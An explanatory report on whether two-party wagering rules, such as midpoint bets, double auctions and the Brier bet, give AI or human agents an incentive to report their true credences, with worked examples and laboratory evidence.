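# Can pairwise wagers between AI agents elicit truthful credences?

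## What is a wager between two agents, and when is it truthful?

A wager is an agreement between two parties to exchange money according to whether some event happens. People mostly bet for profit or amusement, but someone who offers 7 to 3 on an event also reveals roughly how likely they think it is. Economists and computer scientists have designed betting rules mainly to obtain this information. *An Axiomatic Characterization of Wagering Mechanisms* (Lambert, Langford and colleagues, 2014) studies rules under which participants put up money and state probabilities, and the rule divides the pot once everyone knows the outcome.

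The smallest wager involves two agents. Each has a credence, the probability it actually gives to an event, and makes a report, the probability it states. A rule turns the two reports into a bet. An agent's report can differ from its credence, and whoever wants to know the credences sees only the reports. The question is therefore whether the rule gives each agent an incentive to report its credence.

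### Contracts, prices and stakes

The arithmetic of a wager is easier with contracts than with the odds bookmakers quote. A contract pays 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. Its price is what the buyer pays the seller for one contract, and the stake is the number of contracts traded. *Gambling under unknown probabilities as a proxy for real world decisions* (Aldous and Bruss, 2020) gives an example from the racetrack. A bettor who puts 7 dollars on a horse at 4 to 1 against stands to win 28 dollars or lose 7, which is the same as buying 35 contracts at 0.20 dollars each. A price of 0.7 means odds of 7 to 3 in favor.

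Suppose an agent with credence p buys n contracts at price x. It gains n(1 − x) if the event happens and loses nx if it does not, so it expects to gain

p · n(1 − x) − (1 − p) · nx = n(p − x).

The seller, with credence q, takes the other side of every payment and expects to gain n(x − q). Both the buyer and the seller therefore expect to profit whenever the price x lies between q and p. Neither has miscalculated, but they disagree about how likely the event is.

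Suppose agent A has credence 0.8 in an event, agent B has credence 0.6, and A buys one contract from B at the midpoint price of 0.7. A gains 0.30 if the event happens and loses 0.70 if it doesn't, so A expects to gain 0.8 × 0.30 − 0.2 × 0.70 = 0.10. B expects to gain 0.4 × 0.70 − 0.6 × 0.30, which is also 0.10. They cannot both be right, and if the true chance of the event is 0.75, A makes 0.05 per contract on average and B loses the same amount.

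The two expected gains add up to n(p − q), or 0.20 per contract here, regardless of the price. The price only determines how the two sides divide that total. At 0.65, A would expect 0.15 and B 0.05. An outsider can take most of the total. A broker who sells A a contract at 0.78 and buys one from B at 0.62 keeps 0.16 whatever the outcome. Su's *Risk-Free Betting on Different Beliefs* shows the same strategy with two football fans who each back a different team.

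The price divides a fixed sum between the two agents, so each would like to move it in its own favor. Aldous and Bruss call the midpoint bet "a gentleman's bet" and concede in a footnote that someone who was not a gentleman might consider misstating the probability. If the stake stays the same whatever the agents say, A has a reason to state a probability below 0.8 to lower the price.

### Two standards of truthfulness

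Under the stricter standard, honesty is a dominant strategy, meaning that A's best report is its credence, whatever B reports. *Randomized Wagering Mechanisms* (Chen, Liu and Wang, 2018) calls this incentive compatibility and distinguishes a weak form, in which no other report does better than the honest one, from a strict form, in which every other report does worse. A rule that never lets anyone trade meets the weak form but not the strict one, since every report earns zero.

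A dominant strategy is useful because A can follow it without guessing B's credence or judging whether B is clever or honest. Garrabrant's *Even Odds*, a blog post about how two friends should settle a bet, uses the term "strategy proof" for the same idea, and rejects the plan of writing down two probabilities and averaging them because it is not strategy proof.

A weaker standard lets the agents misstate their credences as long as an observer can work out their true credences from their reports. To do this, the observer needs to know the agents' strategies in equilibrium, where each agent's strategy is the best response to the other's. A strategy is a rule for turning any credence the agent might have into a report, since neither agent knows the other's credence in advance. For example, if every buyer in an equilibrium reports its credence minus 0.05, the reports are untruthful, but an observer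 who knows the pattern can recover the buyers' credences by adding 0.05.

To undo shading, an observer has to know which equilibrium the agents are playing, and that usually depends on what the agents believe about each other. *An Information Theoretic Framework For Designing Information Elicitation Mechanisms That Reward Truth-telling* (2016) describes equilibria in which agents swap the labels on their reports, as if everyone had agreed to write "yes" for "no". The reports still contain all the information, but an observer who takes them at face value gets the answers backwards.

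Sometimes credences can't be recovered from reports, because agents with different credences make the same report. Parimutuel betting, the system at many racetracks, has this problem. Bettors put money on a horse, and those who picked the winner share the pool in proportion to their bets. The available bets can be too coarse to separate one credence from another, so even a perfectly informed observer can't recover what each bettor thought. Lambert and colleagues also point out that the best bet depends on what everyone else does, so there is generally no dominant strategy. Even simple versions of the game can have several equilibria. A betting system can therefore fail both standards and still be commercially viable for a century.

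### Proper scoring rules

An older way to get honest probabilities scores one agent at a time. In *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*, Brier (1950) was worried about weather forecasters who forecast something other than what they expected in order to score better. He wanted a score that gave them no reason to do this.

A scoring rule assigns a payment or a penalty to a report once the outcome is known. The rule is proper if an agent expects no other report to score better than its credence, and strictly proper if it expects every other report to score worse. *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation* (Gneiting and Raftery, 2005) uses rewards that the forecaster wants to maximise, while *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation* (Waghmare and Ziegel, 2025) uses penalties, so their definitions differ only in sign.

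The Brier score is a penalty, the squared gap between the report and the outcome. To see that it is strictly proper, take an agent with credence p that reports r. With probability p the event happens and the penalty is (1 − r)²; otherwise the penalty is r². The expected penalty is

p(1 − r)² + (1 − p)r² = r² − 2pr + p = (r − p)² + p(1 − p).

The last term does not contain r, so the agent's report does not affect it. The other term is zero when r = p and positive otherwise, so reporting r instead of p adds exactly (r − p)² to the agent's expected penalty. Agent A, with credence 0.8, expects a penalty of 0.16 if it reports honestly and 0.17 if it reports 0.7 or 0.9.

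Brier's figures show the same thing. His version of the score adds the squared gaps for "rain" and "no rain", so it runs from 0 to 2 and is twice the modern one. In his sample it rained on 3 of 10 occasions. A forecaster who always said 0.3 would score 0.42, and one who always said 0.2 would score 0.44. Half the difference is 0.01, the square of the 0.1 by which the second forecaster was off.

A score can easily look just as reasonable and still fail to reward honesty. Shalizi's teaching notes *Proper Scoring Rules* (2026) include an example as an exercise, in which the penalty is the absolute gap between the stated probability and the outcome. If A's credence is 0.8, it expects to lose 0.32 by reporting 0.8 but only 0.20 by reporting 1. Under this penalty, any agent that thinks the event more likely than not should claim to be certain of it.

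The Brier score only weakly discourages small misreports, a limitation that will come up again with bets. The honest report is best, but a report that differs from the agent's credence by 0.01 raises the expected penalty by only 0.0001, so an agent with even a slight reason to misreport may do so.

### Why bet, if a score already works?

Agents wager with each other instead of being paid for their scores mostly because someone has to fund those payments. Suppose a sponsor pays each agent 1 minus its Brier score. If the agents honestly report 0.8 and 0.6, the sponsor pays 0.96 + 0.84 = 1.80 if the event happens and 0.36 + 0.64 = 1.00 if it does not. The sponsor could pay a tenth as much, but an agent's expected loss from misreporting would also shrink to a tenth.

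The sponsor also pays agents that know nothing. Such an agent can report 0.5, collect 0.75 whatever happens, and come back under another name to collect it again. Lambert and colleagues object that any scheme in which no participant can lose rewards the uninformed and even the misinformed, and encourages fake identities.

A bet needs no outside money because whatever one agent wins, the other loses. This property is called budget balance. Without a sponsor, however, the agents must accept some risk of losing, and a cautious agent may prefer not to bet. Two well-informed agents who agree also earn nothing from each other, whereas a sponsor's score would pay them both. Still, a bet may be the only option when nobody will fund the exercise or when the agents are settling a dispute among themselves. The obvious way to try to make a bet reward honesty, as a scoring rule does, is to have each agent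 pay the other its own Brier score.

### What the terms mean for an AI agent

When the agents are AI systems, "payment" means either reward, the number that a training process uses to adjust a model's behaviour, or the balance of an account that the agent is told to increase. The calculations above assume that the agent maximises its expected payment. That is a fair approximation for people and small sums of money, but it needs an argument for a language model. *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another* (Yamin, Tang and colleagues, 2026) notes that it is hard to justify attributing any specific utility to such a model, and hard to incentivise one credibly in a simulation. A prompt that promises ten points for a good forecast is, as far as anyone can tell from outside, just more text. Reward during training is different because it changes the model whether or not the model "cares" about it.

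"Credence" also needs a definition that does not depend on introspection. *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* sets out a long-standing one from philosophy, the betting interpretation, on which an agent believes a proposition to degree x if and only if it would pay up to x for a contract on it and would sell one for x. The price is a take-it-or-leave-it offer, so the agent cannot move it by misrepresenting its belief and gains nothing by trying. The definition therefore avoids circularity, even though agents can bet strategically when their answers affect the price.

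Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, measure a model's credence by putting each case to it through 16 different prompts, some of which ask for a probability, some for a decision, and some for a yes or no to a bet at stated odds. They then look for the single number between 0 and 1 that best predicts all the answers. This report uses "credence" in the same sense, to mean the probability that best predicts an agent's choices. The probability a model states when asked is good evidence of its credence, at least for the most capable models, but the two can differ, which is why it makes sense to ask whether a model's report is truthful.

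It seems best to treat each agent in a wager as a running instance, meaning a model together with the text in its context. Smolin and Wilder found that when the same model reasoned about the same case several times, its stated probabilities clustered by line of reasoning, and the choice of line accounted for about half of the variation. Under this definition, two copies of one model can disagree and bet against each other.

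### Fixed beliefs and common priors

So far, we have assumed that A's credence of 0.8 and B's credence of 0.6 are fixed. A would not revise its credence on hearing B's report, nor would B on hearing A's. The literature calls this assumption "immutable beliefs". The definition of a dominant strategy depends on it, because "whatever B reports" makes sense as a test only if A's credence stays the same while B's report varies.

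The main alternative is to assume a common prior. The agents would then agree if they had the same information, so their credences differ only because they have seen different things. *Common Knowledge and Disparate Priors* calls this assumption the Harsanyi doctrine and describes it as widely adopted in economics and game theory.

In the example, whether B should sell to A at 0.7 depends on whether the agents have fixed beliefs or a common prior. With fixed beliefs, B stays at 0.6 and gains by selling. Now suppose A and B both started at 0.5. A then consulted a test that is right 80 percent of the time, B consulted a separate one that is right 60 percent of the time, and both tests came out positive. That gives the same credences, 0.8 and 0.6. But if B learns that A's test was positive, B should move to about 0.86, because the two results together give odds of 4 × 1.5 = 6 to 1. B then no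 longer wants to sell at 0.7. So with a common prior, A's eagerness to buy is evidence that B's credence may be too low.

Chen and colleagues regard the two assumptions as extremes and place real people somewhere between them, arguably nearer to fixed beliefs, since people "agree to disagree". AI agents may not belong in the same place. Two copies of one model that have read different documents began with the same weights, which is about as close to a literal common prior as one could find, though they may or may not update on each other's reports as the theory requires.

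## What do agents report when the stake is fixed and the odds are split down the middle?

Under the split-the-difference rule, two agents trade one contract at the average of their reports. If A, with credence 0.8, and B, with credence 0.6, both report honestly, the price is 0.70 and each expects to gain 0.10. Now suppose A finds out that B will report 0.6. If A reports r, it pays (r + 0.6)/2 and expects to gain

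0.8 − (r + 0.6)/2.

Every 0.01 that A cuts from its report lowers the price it pays by 0.005. If A reports 0.61, it pays 0.605 and expects to gain 0.195, almost twice what it would expect to gain by reporting honestly.

A proper scoring rule needs a large penalty to offset A's incentive to shade its report toward B's. Under the Brier score, a misreport of 0.01 loses A 0.0001, but it gains A 0.005 on the bet, fifty times as much. A sponsor could add a Brier penalty to the bet, but it would have to be 25 times the standard one to reduce A's shading to 0.01. The incentive is this strong because the stake is fixed, so A still trades a whole contract however close its report moves to B's. If the stake shrank as the reports converged, A would give up part of the trade by shading.

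A does worse if it reports below B. If A reports 0.59 and the agents agreed beforehand that A can only buy, there is no bet and A gains nothing. If instead the lower report always sells, A sells for 0.595 a contract that it values at 0.80, an expected loss of 0.205. An agent that doesn't know the other's report has to weigh a better price against these risks, so its best report depends on what it believes about the other agent. Honesty is therefore not a dominant strategy, which was Garrabrant's objection to averaging. The weaker standard could still hold if an observer can work out the credences from the shaded reports.

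### Naming the odds and letting the other agent pick a side

People often try to avoid the problem by having one person name the odds and the other choose a side, as when one person cuts a cake and the other chooses a slice. *Symmetric Divide-and-Choose* (Van Essen and Wooders, 2024) traces this idea back nearly 3,000 years. Business partners in the United States use a version called the Texas Shootout, in which one partner names a price and the other must either buy the first partner's share or sell their own at that price.

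In a bet, A names a price and B either buys or sells one contract at it. If A's credence is 0.8 and it names 0.8, it expects to gain nothing, whichever side B takes. If A names any other price, B may take the side that gives A an expected loss. Honesty is therefore the safe choice, and for partnerships Van Essen and Wooders prove that no other choice has as good a worst case. But an agent that is always honest never expects to profit. If A has guessed that B's credence is 0.6, it can name 0.61, and B will sell, which gives A an expected gain of 0.19.

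A rough idea of B's credence is enough to make shading worthwhile. Write F(x) for the probability that B's credence is below x, in which case B sells at x. An A with credence p then expects to gain

F(x)(p − x) + (1 − F(x))(x − p) = (2F(x) − 1)(p − x).

A expects to gain whenever the price x lies between A's credence p and the median of B's possible credences. If A thinks B's credence is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 1, A's best price is p/2 + 1/4, which is halfway between p and 0.5. With a credence of 0.8, A names 0.65 and expects to gain 0.3 × 0.15 = 0.045. Van Essen and Wooders find the same pattern for a partner who names a price for half a business.

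B's freedom to choose a side restrains A somewhat. *Bargaining among partners* (Loertscher and Marx, 2024) derives the best offer for a buyer whose counterpart can only sell or refuse. With the same spread of credences, that offer is half the buyer's credence, or 0.40 for A.

B has no reason to lie under this scheme, but its choice only shows whether its credence is above or below 0.65. The agents can also end up on the wrong sides of the bet. If B's credence is 0.7, it buys at 0.65 from A, even though A values the contract more, at 0.80. Van Essen and Wooders calculate that such mistakes waste 6.25 percent of the possible gains.

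Naming the price is also less profitable than choosing a side. With uniform credences, the agent that names the price expects to gain 1/24 of a contract on average, and the agent that chooses expects 13/48, more than six times as much. Van Essen and Wooders credit McAfee with proving in 1992 that the chooser has the advantage in partnerships. They also describe a laboratory experiment in which people accepted significant waiting costs to avoid going first. Two agents that understood the scheme might each wait for the other to name the price.

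### When the agents know their sides in advance

Suppose that A can only buy and B can only sell, perhaps because they are football fans who will each back only their own team. A submits a bid and B submits an ask. If the bid is at least as high as the ask, they trade at the midpoint; otherwise there is no bet. Chatterjee and Samuelson (1983), in *Bargaining under Incomplete Information*, analysed this rule, which economists call a double auction, for a buyer and a seller haggling over a good. Their analysis carries over to bets, with A's credence in place of the most the buyer would pay and B's credence in place of the least the seller would accept.

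To find an equilibrium, assume that each credence is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 1, that the two credences are independent, and that both agents know this. Guess that the seller's asks are spread evenly above some lowest ask c. A buyer that bids b gets a bet whenever the ask falls between c and b, which happens with a probability proportional to b − c. The average ask in that range is (b + c)/2, so the average price is (3b + c)/4. A buyer with credence p therefore expects a gain proportional to

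(b − c) · (p − (3b + c)/4).

The first factor grows with the bid and the second shrinks. Setting the derivative to zero gives a best bid of 2p/3 + c/3. The same argument for a seller with credence q gives a best ask of 2q/3 + e/3, where e is the highest bid any buyer makes.

The two strategies have to fit together. The lowest ask comes from a seller with credence 0, so c = e/3. The highest bid comes from a buyer with credence 1, so e = 2/3 + c/3. The solution is c = 1/4 and e = 3/4, which means that

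the buyer bids 2p/3 + 1/12, and the seller asks 2q/3 + 1/4.

A bids 0.617 and B asks 0.65, so there is no bet, although both would have accepted one at 0.70. Given how sellers behave, A would do worse by bidding honestly. A bid of 0.617 leads to a bet 55 percent of the time and has an expected gain of 0.151. An honest bid of 0.80 would lead to a bet 82.5 percent of the time, but at worse prices, so A's expected gain would be only 0.113.

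The bid reaches the ask only if the buyer's credence exceeds the seller's by at least 1/4. That happens in 9/32 of all cases, although the buyer has the higher credence in half of them. The agents still make the bets with the largest disagreements, so their average gain is 9/64 of a contract, out of a possible 1/6. The two sides lose 16 percent of the possible gains because of private information (Ausubel, Cramton and Deneckere, 2000, *Bargaining with Incomplete Information*).

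An observer who knows this equilibrium can recover most credences. A bid of 0.617 means a credence of 0.8, and an ask of 0.65 means a credence of 0.6. But a buyer with a credence below 1/4 never gets a bet, because no seller asks for less than that. Such a buyer loses nothing by bidding 0.02 or 0.2, so its bid is not reliable evidence of its credence. The same is true of the asks of sellers with credences above 3/4. At least one agent has a credence in these ranges in 7/16 of cases.

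The equilibrium also depends on the agents giving up when the bid falls short of the ask. In 7/32 of cases, including A and B's, the reports show that a bet would have suited both sides. The agents then have reason to try again, and Ausubel and colleagues point out that even talking beforehand may upset the equilibrium. If A expected a second chance, it would probably bid less the first time.

The same rule also has many other equilibria, which is a more serious problem for an observer. Leininger, Linhart and Radner (1989), in *Equilibria of the sealed-bid mechanism for bargaining with incomplete information*, describe two infinite families for uniformly distributed values. In one family, the offers change smoothly with the agent's value, and in the other they jump between a few levels. Some of these equilibria do as well as any rule could, while others produce no gains.

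In a simple example of the second kind, every buyer with a credence of at least 0.5 bids 0.5, and every other buyer bids 0. Sellers with credences up to 0.5 ask 0.5, and the rest ask 1. Neither side can gain by departing from this, and each report reveals only which side of 0.5 the credence is on. In another equilibrium, every buyer bids 0 and every seller asks 1, so nobody bets and the reports reveal nothing. Leininger and colleagues found these results discouraging for practical use of the rule, unless people turned out to stick to the linear equilibrium.

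### A limit on every rule with fixed sides

When the sides are fixed, both agents would welcome a bet at some odds only if the buyer has the higher credence. Myerson and Satterthwaite proved in 1983 that if it is uncertain whether the buyer does, no alternative to the midpoint rule can produce a bet in exactly those cases while meeting three conditions: honest reporting is an equilibrium, no agent expects to lose by taking part, and no outsider adds money.

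The first condition is less restrictive than it looks. If a rule has an equilibrium in which agents shade, the shading can be built into the rule, so that agents state their credences and a program converts them into the shaded bids. Honesty is then an equilibrium of the new rule and produces the same bets at the same prices. Economists call this the revelation principle, and it means that a proof about honest rules also covers rules under which agents shade.

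Ausubel and colleagues' proof starts from a rule that does make honesty a dominant strategy. The buyer pays the seller's reported credence q, and the seller receives the buyer's reported credence p. Neither agent can influence its own price, so neither has a reason to misreport. But each agent gains p − q, and the bet creates only p − q in total, so an outsider has to supply the other p − q. With uniform credences, this subsidy averages 1/6 of a contract.

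The agents could try to cover the cost with an entry fee. The fee can't depend on an agent's report, or the agent would have a reason to misreport. Because a buyer with credence 0 never bets and won't pay to enter, no buyer can be charged. Sellers can't be charged either, because a seller with credence 1 never bets. Ausubel and colleagues show that any other rule that elicits honest reports and produces all the worthwhile bets gives the agents the same expected payoffs, apart from a constant, so it has the same deficit.

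Honesty is still possible if the agents give up some bets. For example, an outsider can fix the price at 0.5 and let each agent say yes or no. Neither agent can move the price, so each answers honestly. If their credences are uniformly distributed, they capture 75 percent of the possible gains, and an observer learns which side of 0.5 each credence is on. The linear equilibrium of the double auction captures 84 percent, the most any rule can achieve in this case without a subsidy.

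The theorem assumes that the agents are indifferent to risk and that their credences are independent. Ausubel and colleagues note that trade without waste may be possible when the two sides' values are correlated. That exception could matter for AI agents that have read much of the same evidence.

Competition among traders also reduces shading, but a wager between two agents has no such competition. With m buyers and m sellers in one market, shading falls roughly in proportion to 1/m, and the wasted gains fall in proportion to 1/m². With six traders on each side and uniform values, the traders capture more than 99 percent of the gains.

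### What people do in the laboratory

Radner and Schotter (1989), in *The sealed-bid mechanism*, ran eight experiments on the double auction to see which of the many equilibria people would play. Their subjects captured a large share of the gains and behaved broadly as the linear equilibrium predicts. Schmidt and Zultan, in *Unilateral Face-to-face Communication in Ultimatum Bargaining*, report that in one comparison the subjects captured 92 percent of the possible gains when they were anonymous and over 99 percent when they met face to face.

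Valley, Thompson and colleagues (2002), in *How Communication Improves Efficiency in Bargaining Games*, also found that people who talked first did better than any equilibrium without talk allows. The bargainers did this by coordinating on a single price that reflected both valuations. An observer therefore sees the same number from both sides and can't tell how much each side valued the good.

Later experiments tested whether people stop shading when they gain nothing by it. *Resistance to truthful revelation in bargaining* (Parco and Murphy, 2012) compares three versions of the double auction, each played for 50 rounds against changing, anonymous partners. Buyers had values of up to 200 and sellers of up to 100. The first version had no subsidy. In the other two, the experimenters added a bonus to every deal, so that the buyer in effect paid the seller's ask and the seller received the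 buyer's bid. This is the subsidised rule from the proof above, under which nobody gains by shading. One group received a complicated explanation of the bonus, while the other saw a simple formula showing that a player's own offer affected only whether there was a deal.

| | No bonus | Bonus, simply explained |
|---|---|---|
| Rounds that ended in a deal | 54.4% | 67.7% |
| Buyers' bids shaded by more than 5 units | 67.9% | 44.9% |
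| Sellers' asks shaded by more than 5 units | 81.2% | 40.5% |
| Exactly honest bids by buyers | 9.7% | 30.9% |
| Exactly honest asks by sellers | 2.5% | 22.2% |

The bonus and the clear explanation both helped, but more than two-fifths of offers still involved substantial shading. Some of the buyers' shading was harmless, since a buyer with a value above 100 could bid less and still beat every honest seller, but this does not explain the sellers' shading. People seem to haggle out of habit, so a rule that makes honesty optimal does not guarantee honest reports. A few subjects instead asked for less than their value, apparently hoping that buyers would overbid in return and that both would profit at the experimenters' expense.

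### When the reports decide who buys

When two agents each report a probability for an event, they usually don't know whose report will be higher. The obvious rule is that the agent with the higher report buys one contract from the other at the midpoint of the two reports. Each agent then has an incentive to report low in case it is the buyer and high in case it is the seller.

Economists have solved this game in another setting. *Dissolving a Partnership Efficiently* (Cramton, Gibbons and Klemperer, 1987) studies partners who jointly own an asset and want one of them to take it over. Each partner submits a sealed bid, and the highest bidder gets the asset and compensates the others. The paper does not discuss bets, so the short translation that follows is this report's own.

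Let two partners each own half of a contract. To a partner with credence p, the whole contract is worth p and its own half is worth p/2. If the bids are r and s, the higher bidder takes the whole contract and pays the other (r + s)/4, which is half the midpoint. Compared with keeping its half, the higher bidder gains

p − (r + s)/4 − p/2 = ½ · (p − (r + s)/2).

The lower bidder, with credence q, gives up its half and expects to gain ½ · ((r + s)/2 − q). The two bidders' expected gains are half what the buyer and the seller expect from a bet on one contract at the midpoint. Halving every payoff does not change which report is best, so the two games have the same equilibria.

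Cramton and colleagues find the equilibrium for any spread of credences, provided that both agents draw theirs independently from the same distribution. Write F(z) for the probability that a credence is below z, and m for the median. With two agents and a midpoint price, an agent with credence p reports

p − ∫ₘᵖ [F(z) − ½]² dz / [F(p) − ½]².

The fraction is the amount of shading. Between m and p, the squared term in the integral never exceeds the one in the denominator, so an agent never shades by more than its distance from the median. Its report therefore lies between its credence and the median, and an agent at the median reports honestly. Cramton and colleagues also prove that a higher credence always leads to a higher report, so the agent with the higher credence always buys, and no two credences lead to the same report.

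With credences uniform from 0 to 1, the formula reduces to 2p/3 + 1/6, so each agent's report is one third of the way from its credence to 0.5. A reports 0.70, B reports 0.567, and the price is 0.633. A expects to gain 0.167 and B only 0.033. An outsider who took the price for the average of the two credences would underestimate it by 0.067.

A stops at 0.70 because the gain and loss from a slightly higher report cancel out there. If A raises its report by a tiny amount d, the price rises by d/2. This hurts A when it buys, with probability 0.8, and helps when it sells, with probability 0.2, so A loses 0.3d on average. But there is also a chance of 1.5d that A overtakes the other report and buys at about 0.70 instead of selling at about 0.70. For an agent with credence 0.8, buying at that price is worth 0.2 more than selling, so the possible switch adds 0.3d on average. An agent with a credence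 of 0.5 is as likely to buy as to sell, so it has no reason to shade its report in either direction.

A doesn't need to know how much B shades. A's best report would still be 0.70 if B reported honestly or moved some other fixed fraction of the way toward 0.5, as long as B's highest possible report is above 0.70. When B shades more, its reports bunch together. A small increase in A's report is then more likely to overtake B's, but A is also more likely to be the buyer, and the two effects cancel. This makes the equilibrium more believable than the linear one for fixed sides, where the buyer's best bid depends on the lowest ask it expects.

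Rival equilibria are also less of a problem. Van Essen and Wooders analyse a scheme in which both partners name a price and a coin toss decides whose price applies. The average price is the midpoint of the two, so agents that care only about their expected payment face the same problem as under the split-the-difference rule. They prove that the scheme has only one equilibrium in which both partners follow the same smoothly increasing strategy. For uniform values, the bids in that equilibrium match 2p/3 + 1/6 if we double the price of a half share to get the price of the whole.

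Moving the price away from the midpoint does not remove the shading. If the buyer paid its own report, every agent would report 2p/3, and A would report 0.533. If the buyer paid the seller's report, every agent would report 2p/3 + 1/3, and A would report 0.867. By the formula from Cramton and colleagues, an agent would report its true credence only if that credence were 0 under the first rule or 1 under the second.

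### Recovering the credences

An observer who knows that credences are uniform from 0 to 1 can undo the shading by multiplying each report by 1.5 and subtracting 0.25. A's 0.70 becomes 0.80, and B's 0.567 becomes 0.60. So the rule meets the weaker standard of truthfulness, and a bet takes place whenever the agents disagree. No rule could do this if the sides were fixed. Loertscher and Marx find the same contrast in a more general bargaining model. When the two sides' values overlap, complete efficiency is impossible with a fixed buyer and seller but typically possible when both own a share and have equal bargaining power.

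The correction depends, however, on how credences are distributed. If they were uniform from 0.5 to 1, the median would be 0.75, and an agent with a credence of 0.8 would report 0.783. An observer who wrongly used the first correction would turn this report into 0.925, which is further from the agent's credence than the report was. For events that nearly everyone considers likely, an observer who assumes the wrong distribution would do better to use the reports uncorrected.

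With many bets of the same kind, the observer can estimate the distribution from the reports themselves. The condition for a best report can be rearranged to give

p = r + (2H(r) − 1) / (4h(r)),

where H(r) is the share of reports below r and h(r) is how densely the reports cluster around r. In the uniform example, 80 percent of reports are below 0.70 and the density there is 1.5, so the formula adds 0.6/6 = 0.1 and returns 0.80. This only works if all the agents are playing the equilibrium and the events are similar enough to share one distribution. Cramton and colleagues considered a related plan, using some players' bids to estimate the distribution and set side payments, and judged it "both complex and delicate".

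A designer who knows the distribution could also apply the revelation principle and set the price at (p + q)/3 + 1/6, where p and q are the agents' stated credences. Honesty would then be an equilibrium, and the observer would not need to correct the reports. Honesty still would not be a dominant strategy, because if A knew that B would state 0.6, A would again state 0.61.

When both agents know each other's credences, an observer can't recover those credences from their reports. *Empirical bias and efficiency of alpha-auctions* (Brown and Velez, 2019) studies this situation for partnerships, including a divorcing couple's. In a bet, both agents can report the same number, anywhere from B's credence of 0.6 to A's of 0.8, and neither gains by changing its report, provided that A buys in a tie. If both report 0.65, A would lose the purchase by going lower and pay more by going higher. B would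 get less by going lower, and if it went higher it would have to buy a contract it thinks is overpriced. The observer learns only that 0.65 lies between the two credences. Copies of one model that can predict each other's answers may be close to this situation.

In their laboratory experiments, Brown and Velez found that paying the winner's bid favored the person who valued the asset more, and paying the loser's bid favored the other. They found no such systematic bias with the midpoint, so it is a reasonable way to divide the gains fairly, even if it is a flawed way to find out what people think.

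### Why the agents have to commit

The partnership result assumes that agents accept the bet whatever the price turns out to be. They have good reason to agree to this beforehand: if credences are uniformly distributed, an agent with credence p expects to gain p² − p + 1/3 of a contract, on average over the reports it might face. This gain is smallest at p = 0.5, where it is 1/12 of a contract.

An agent can still expect to lose a bet once it knows the price. Suppose B's credence is 0.75 instead of 0.6, and A's is still 0.8. A reports 0.70 and B reports 0.667, so B has to sell a contract it values at 0.75 for 0.683. B expects to lose 0.067, while A expects to gain 0.117. Both agents lowered their reports because they expected to be buyers, but B turned out to be the seller. With uniform credences, a quarter of all cases leave one agent in a bet it expects to lose. This always happens when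 both credences are on the same side of the median and fairly close together.

If B could withdraw after seeing the price, it would do so here, even if A's report did not change B's credence. A would then lose every purchase from a B with a credence above 0.65. Each of those purchases is worth at least 0.10 to A, and without them 0.70 would no longer be A's best report. The agents therefore have to bind themselves before either learns the price, for instance by leaving deposits with a third party. Brown and Velez describe a similar commercial service for business partners, Fair Outcomes. Both sides enter confidential values under an escrow arrangement, and the service then announces a sale to the higher bidder at the midpoint.

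## Can the stake be set so that honesty pays?

The midpoint price gives an agent a reason to shade its report only because the stake is fixed. Suppose the stake is instead twice the gap between the reports. If A reports a and B reports b, A buys 2(a − b) contracts from B at (a + b)/2. If a is below b, this number is negative and A sells. A still gets a better price by moving its report toward B's, but it trades fewer contracts.

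If the event happens, A gains 1 minus the price on each contract, which comes to

2(a − b) · (1 − (a + b)/2) = (a − b)(2 − a − b) = (1 − b)² − (1 − a)².

If the event does not happen, A loses the price of each contract, so its gain is

−2(a − b) · (a + b)/2 = b² − a².

In both cases of this wager, called a Brier bet, A gains B's Brier score minus A's, as if each agent had paid the other its own score.

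A's report affects only A's own score, which A expects to be lowest when it reports its credence. Honesty is therefore a strictly dominant strategy. This result doesn't depend on B's credence, B's strategy or how credences are distributed, all of which mattered when the stake was fixed.

### An example with a scale of $10

The agents can multiply every payment by a constant, the scale, which is also the most either can lose. With a scale of $10 and honest reports of 0.8 and 0.6, A buys four contracts at 0.70. A puts in $2.80, B puts in $1.20, and the winner takes the $4. A expects to gain 0.8 × 1.20 − 0.2 × 2.80 = $0.40, and B expects to gain 0.4 × 2.80 − 0.6 × 1.20 = $0.40.

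If B reports 0.6 and A reports 0.65, the price falls to 0.625 and A expects to gain $0.175 per contract instead of $0.10. But A buys only one contract, so its total expected gain falls from $0.40 to $0.175. The table compares this with a fixed stake of four contracts.

| A's report | Price | Contracts in the Brier bet | A's expected gain, Brier bet | A's expected gain, four contracts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
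| 0.61 | 0.605 | 0.2 | $0.039 | $0.78 |
| 0.65 | 0.625 | 1 | $0.175 | $0.70 |
| 0.70 | 0.650 | 2 | $0.30 | $0.60 |
| 0.80 | 0.700 | 4 | $0.40 | $0.40 |
| 0.90 | 0.750 | 6 | $0.30 | $0.20 |
| 1.00 | 0.800 | 8 | $0 | $0 |

There is a general formula for the Brier bet. As shown earlier, an agent with credence p expects a report of r to score (p − r)² worse than an honest one. It expects the other agent's report of q to score (p − q)² worse, so its

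expected gain = scale × [(p − q)² − (p − r)²].

The first term is what an agent expects to gain by reporting honestly, and the second is what it expects to lose by misreporting. The second term does not contain q, so a misreport of a given size lowers the agent's expected payoff by the same amount whatever the other agent reports.

An honest agent never expects to lose, because (p − q)² is never negative. It still doesn't expect to lose after it learns the price, as long as its beliefs don't change, because the price lies between its credence and the other agent's report. So it has no reason to withdraw, unlike some agents in the partnership scheme.

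The Brier bet is also consistent with Myerson and Satterthwaite's theorem, which concerns trades of a whole contract. Under the Brier bet, agents trade whenever they disagree, but only a little when they nearly agree.

### One small bet at every price

We can see without algebra why the Brier bet works if we picture it as 100 small bets, at prices of 0.005, 0.015 and so on up to 0.995, each for a fifth of a contract. An agent's report is an instruction to buy at every price below it and sell at every price above it. A small bet takes place at each price where one agent wants to buy and the other wants to sell.

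If A reports 0.8 and B reports 0.6, they trade at the 20 prices between 0.6 and 0.8. In total they trade four contracts at an average price of 0.70, which gives the same payoffs as the Brier bet with a scale of $10.

An agent's report determines which of the small bets it accepts, but not their prices. A has credence 0.8, so it expects to gain by buying below 0.80 and to lose by buying above it. If A reports 0.65, it misses the 15 good purchases between 0.65 and 0.80, and its expected gain falls by $0.225. If it reports 0.95, it buys at 15 prices that are too high, which lowers its expected gain by the same amount. If it reports 0.50, it misses all 20 good purchases and sells to B at ten prices between 0.50 and 0.60, which leaves it with an expected loss of $0.50.

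Each small bet works like the earlier scheme, which fixed the price at 0.5. But because there is a bet at every price, an observer learns the credences themselves, not just which side of 0.5 they are on.

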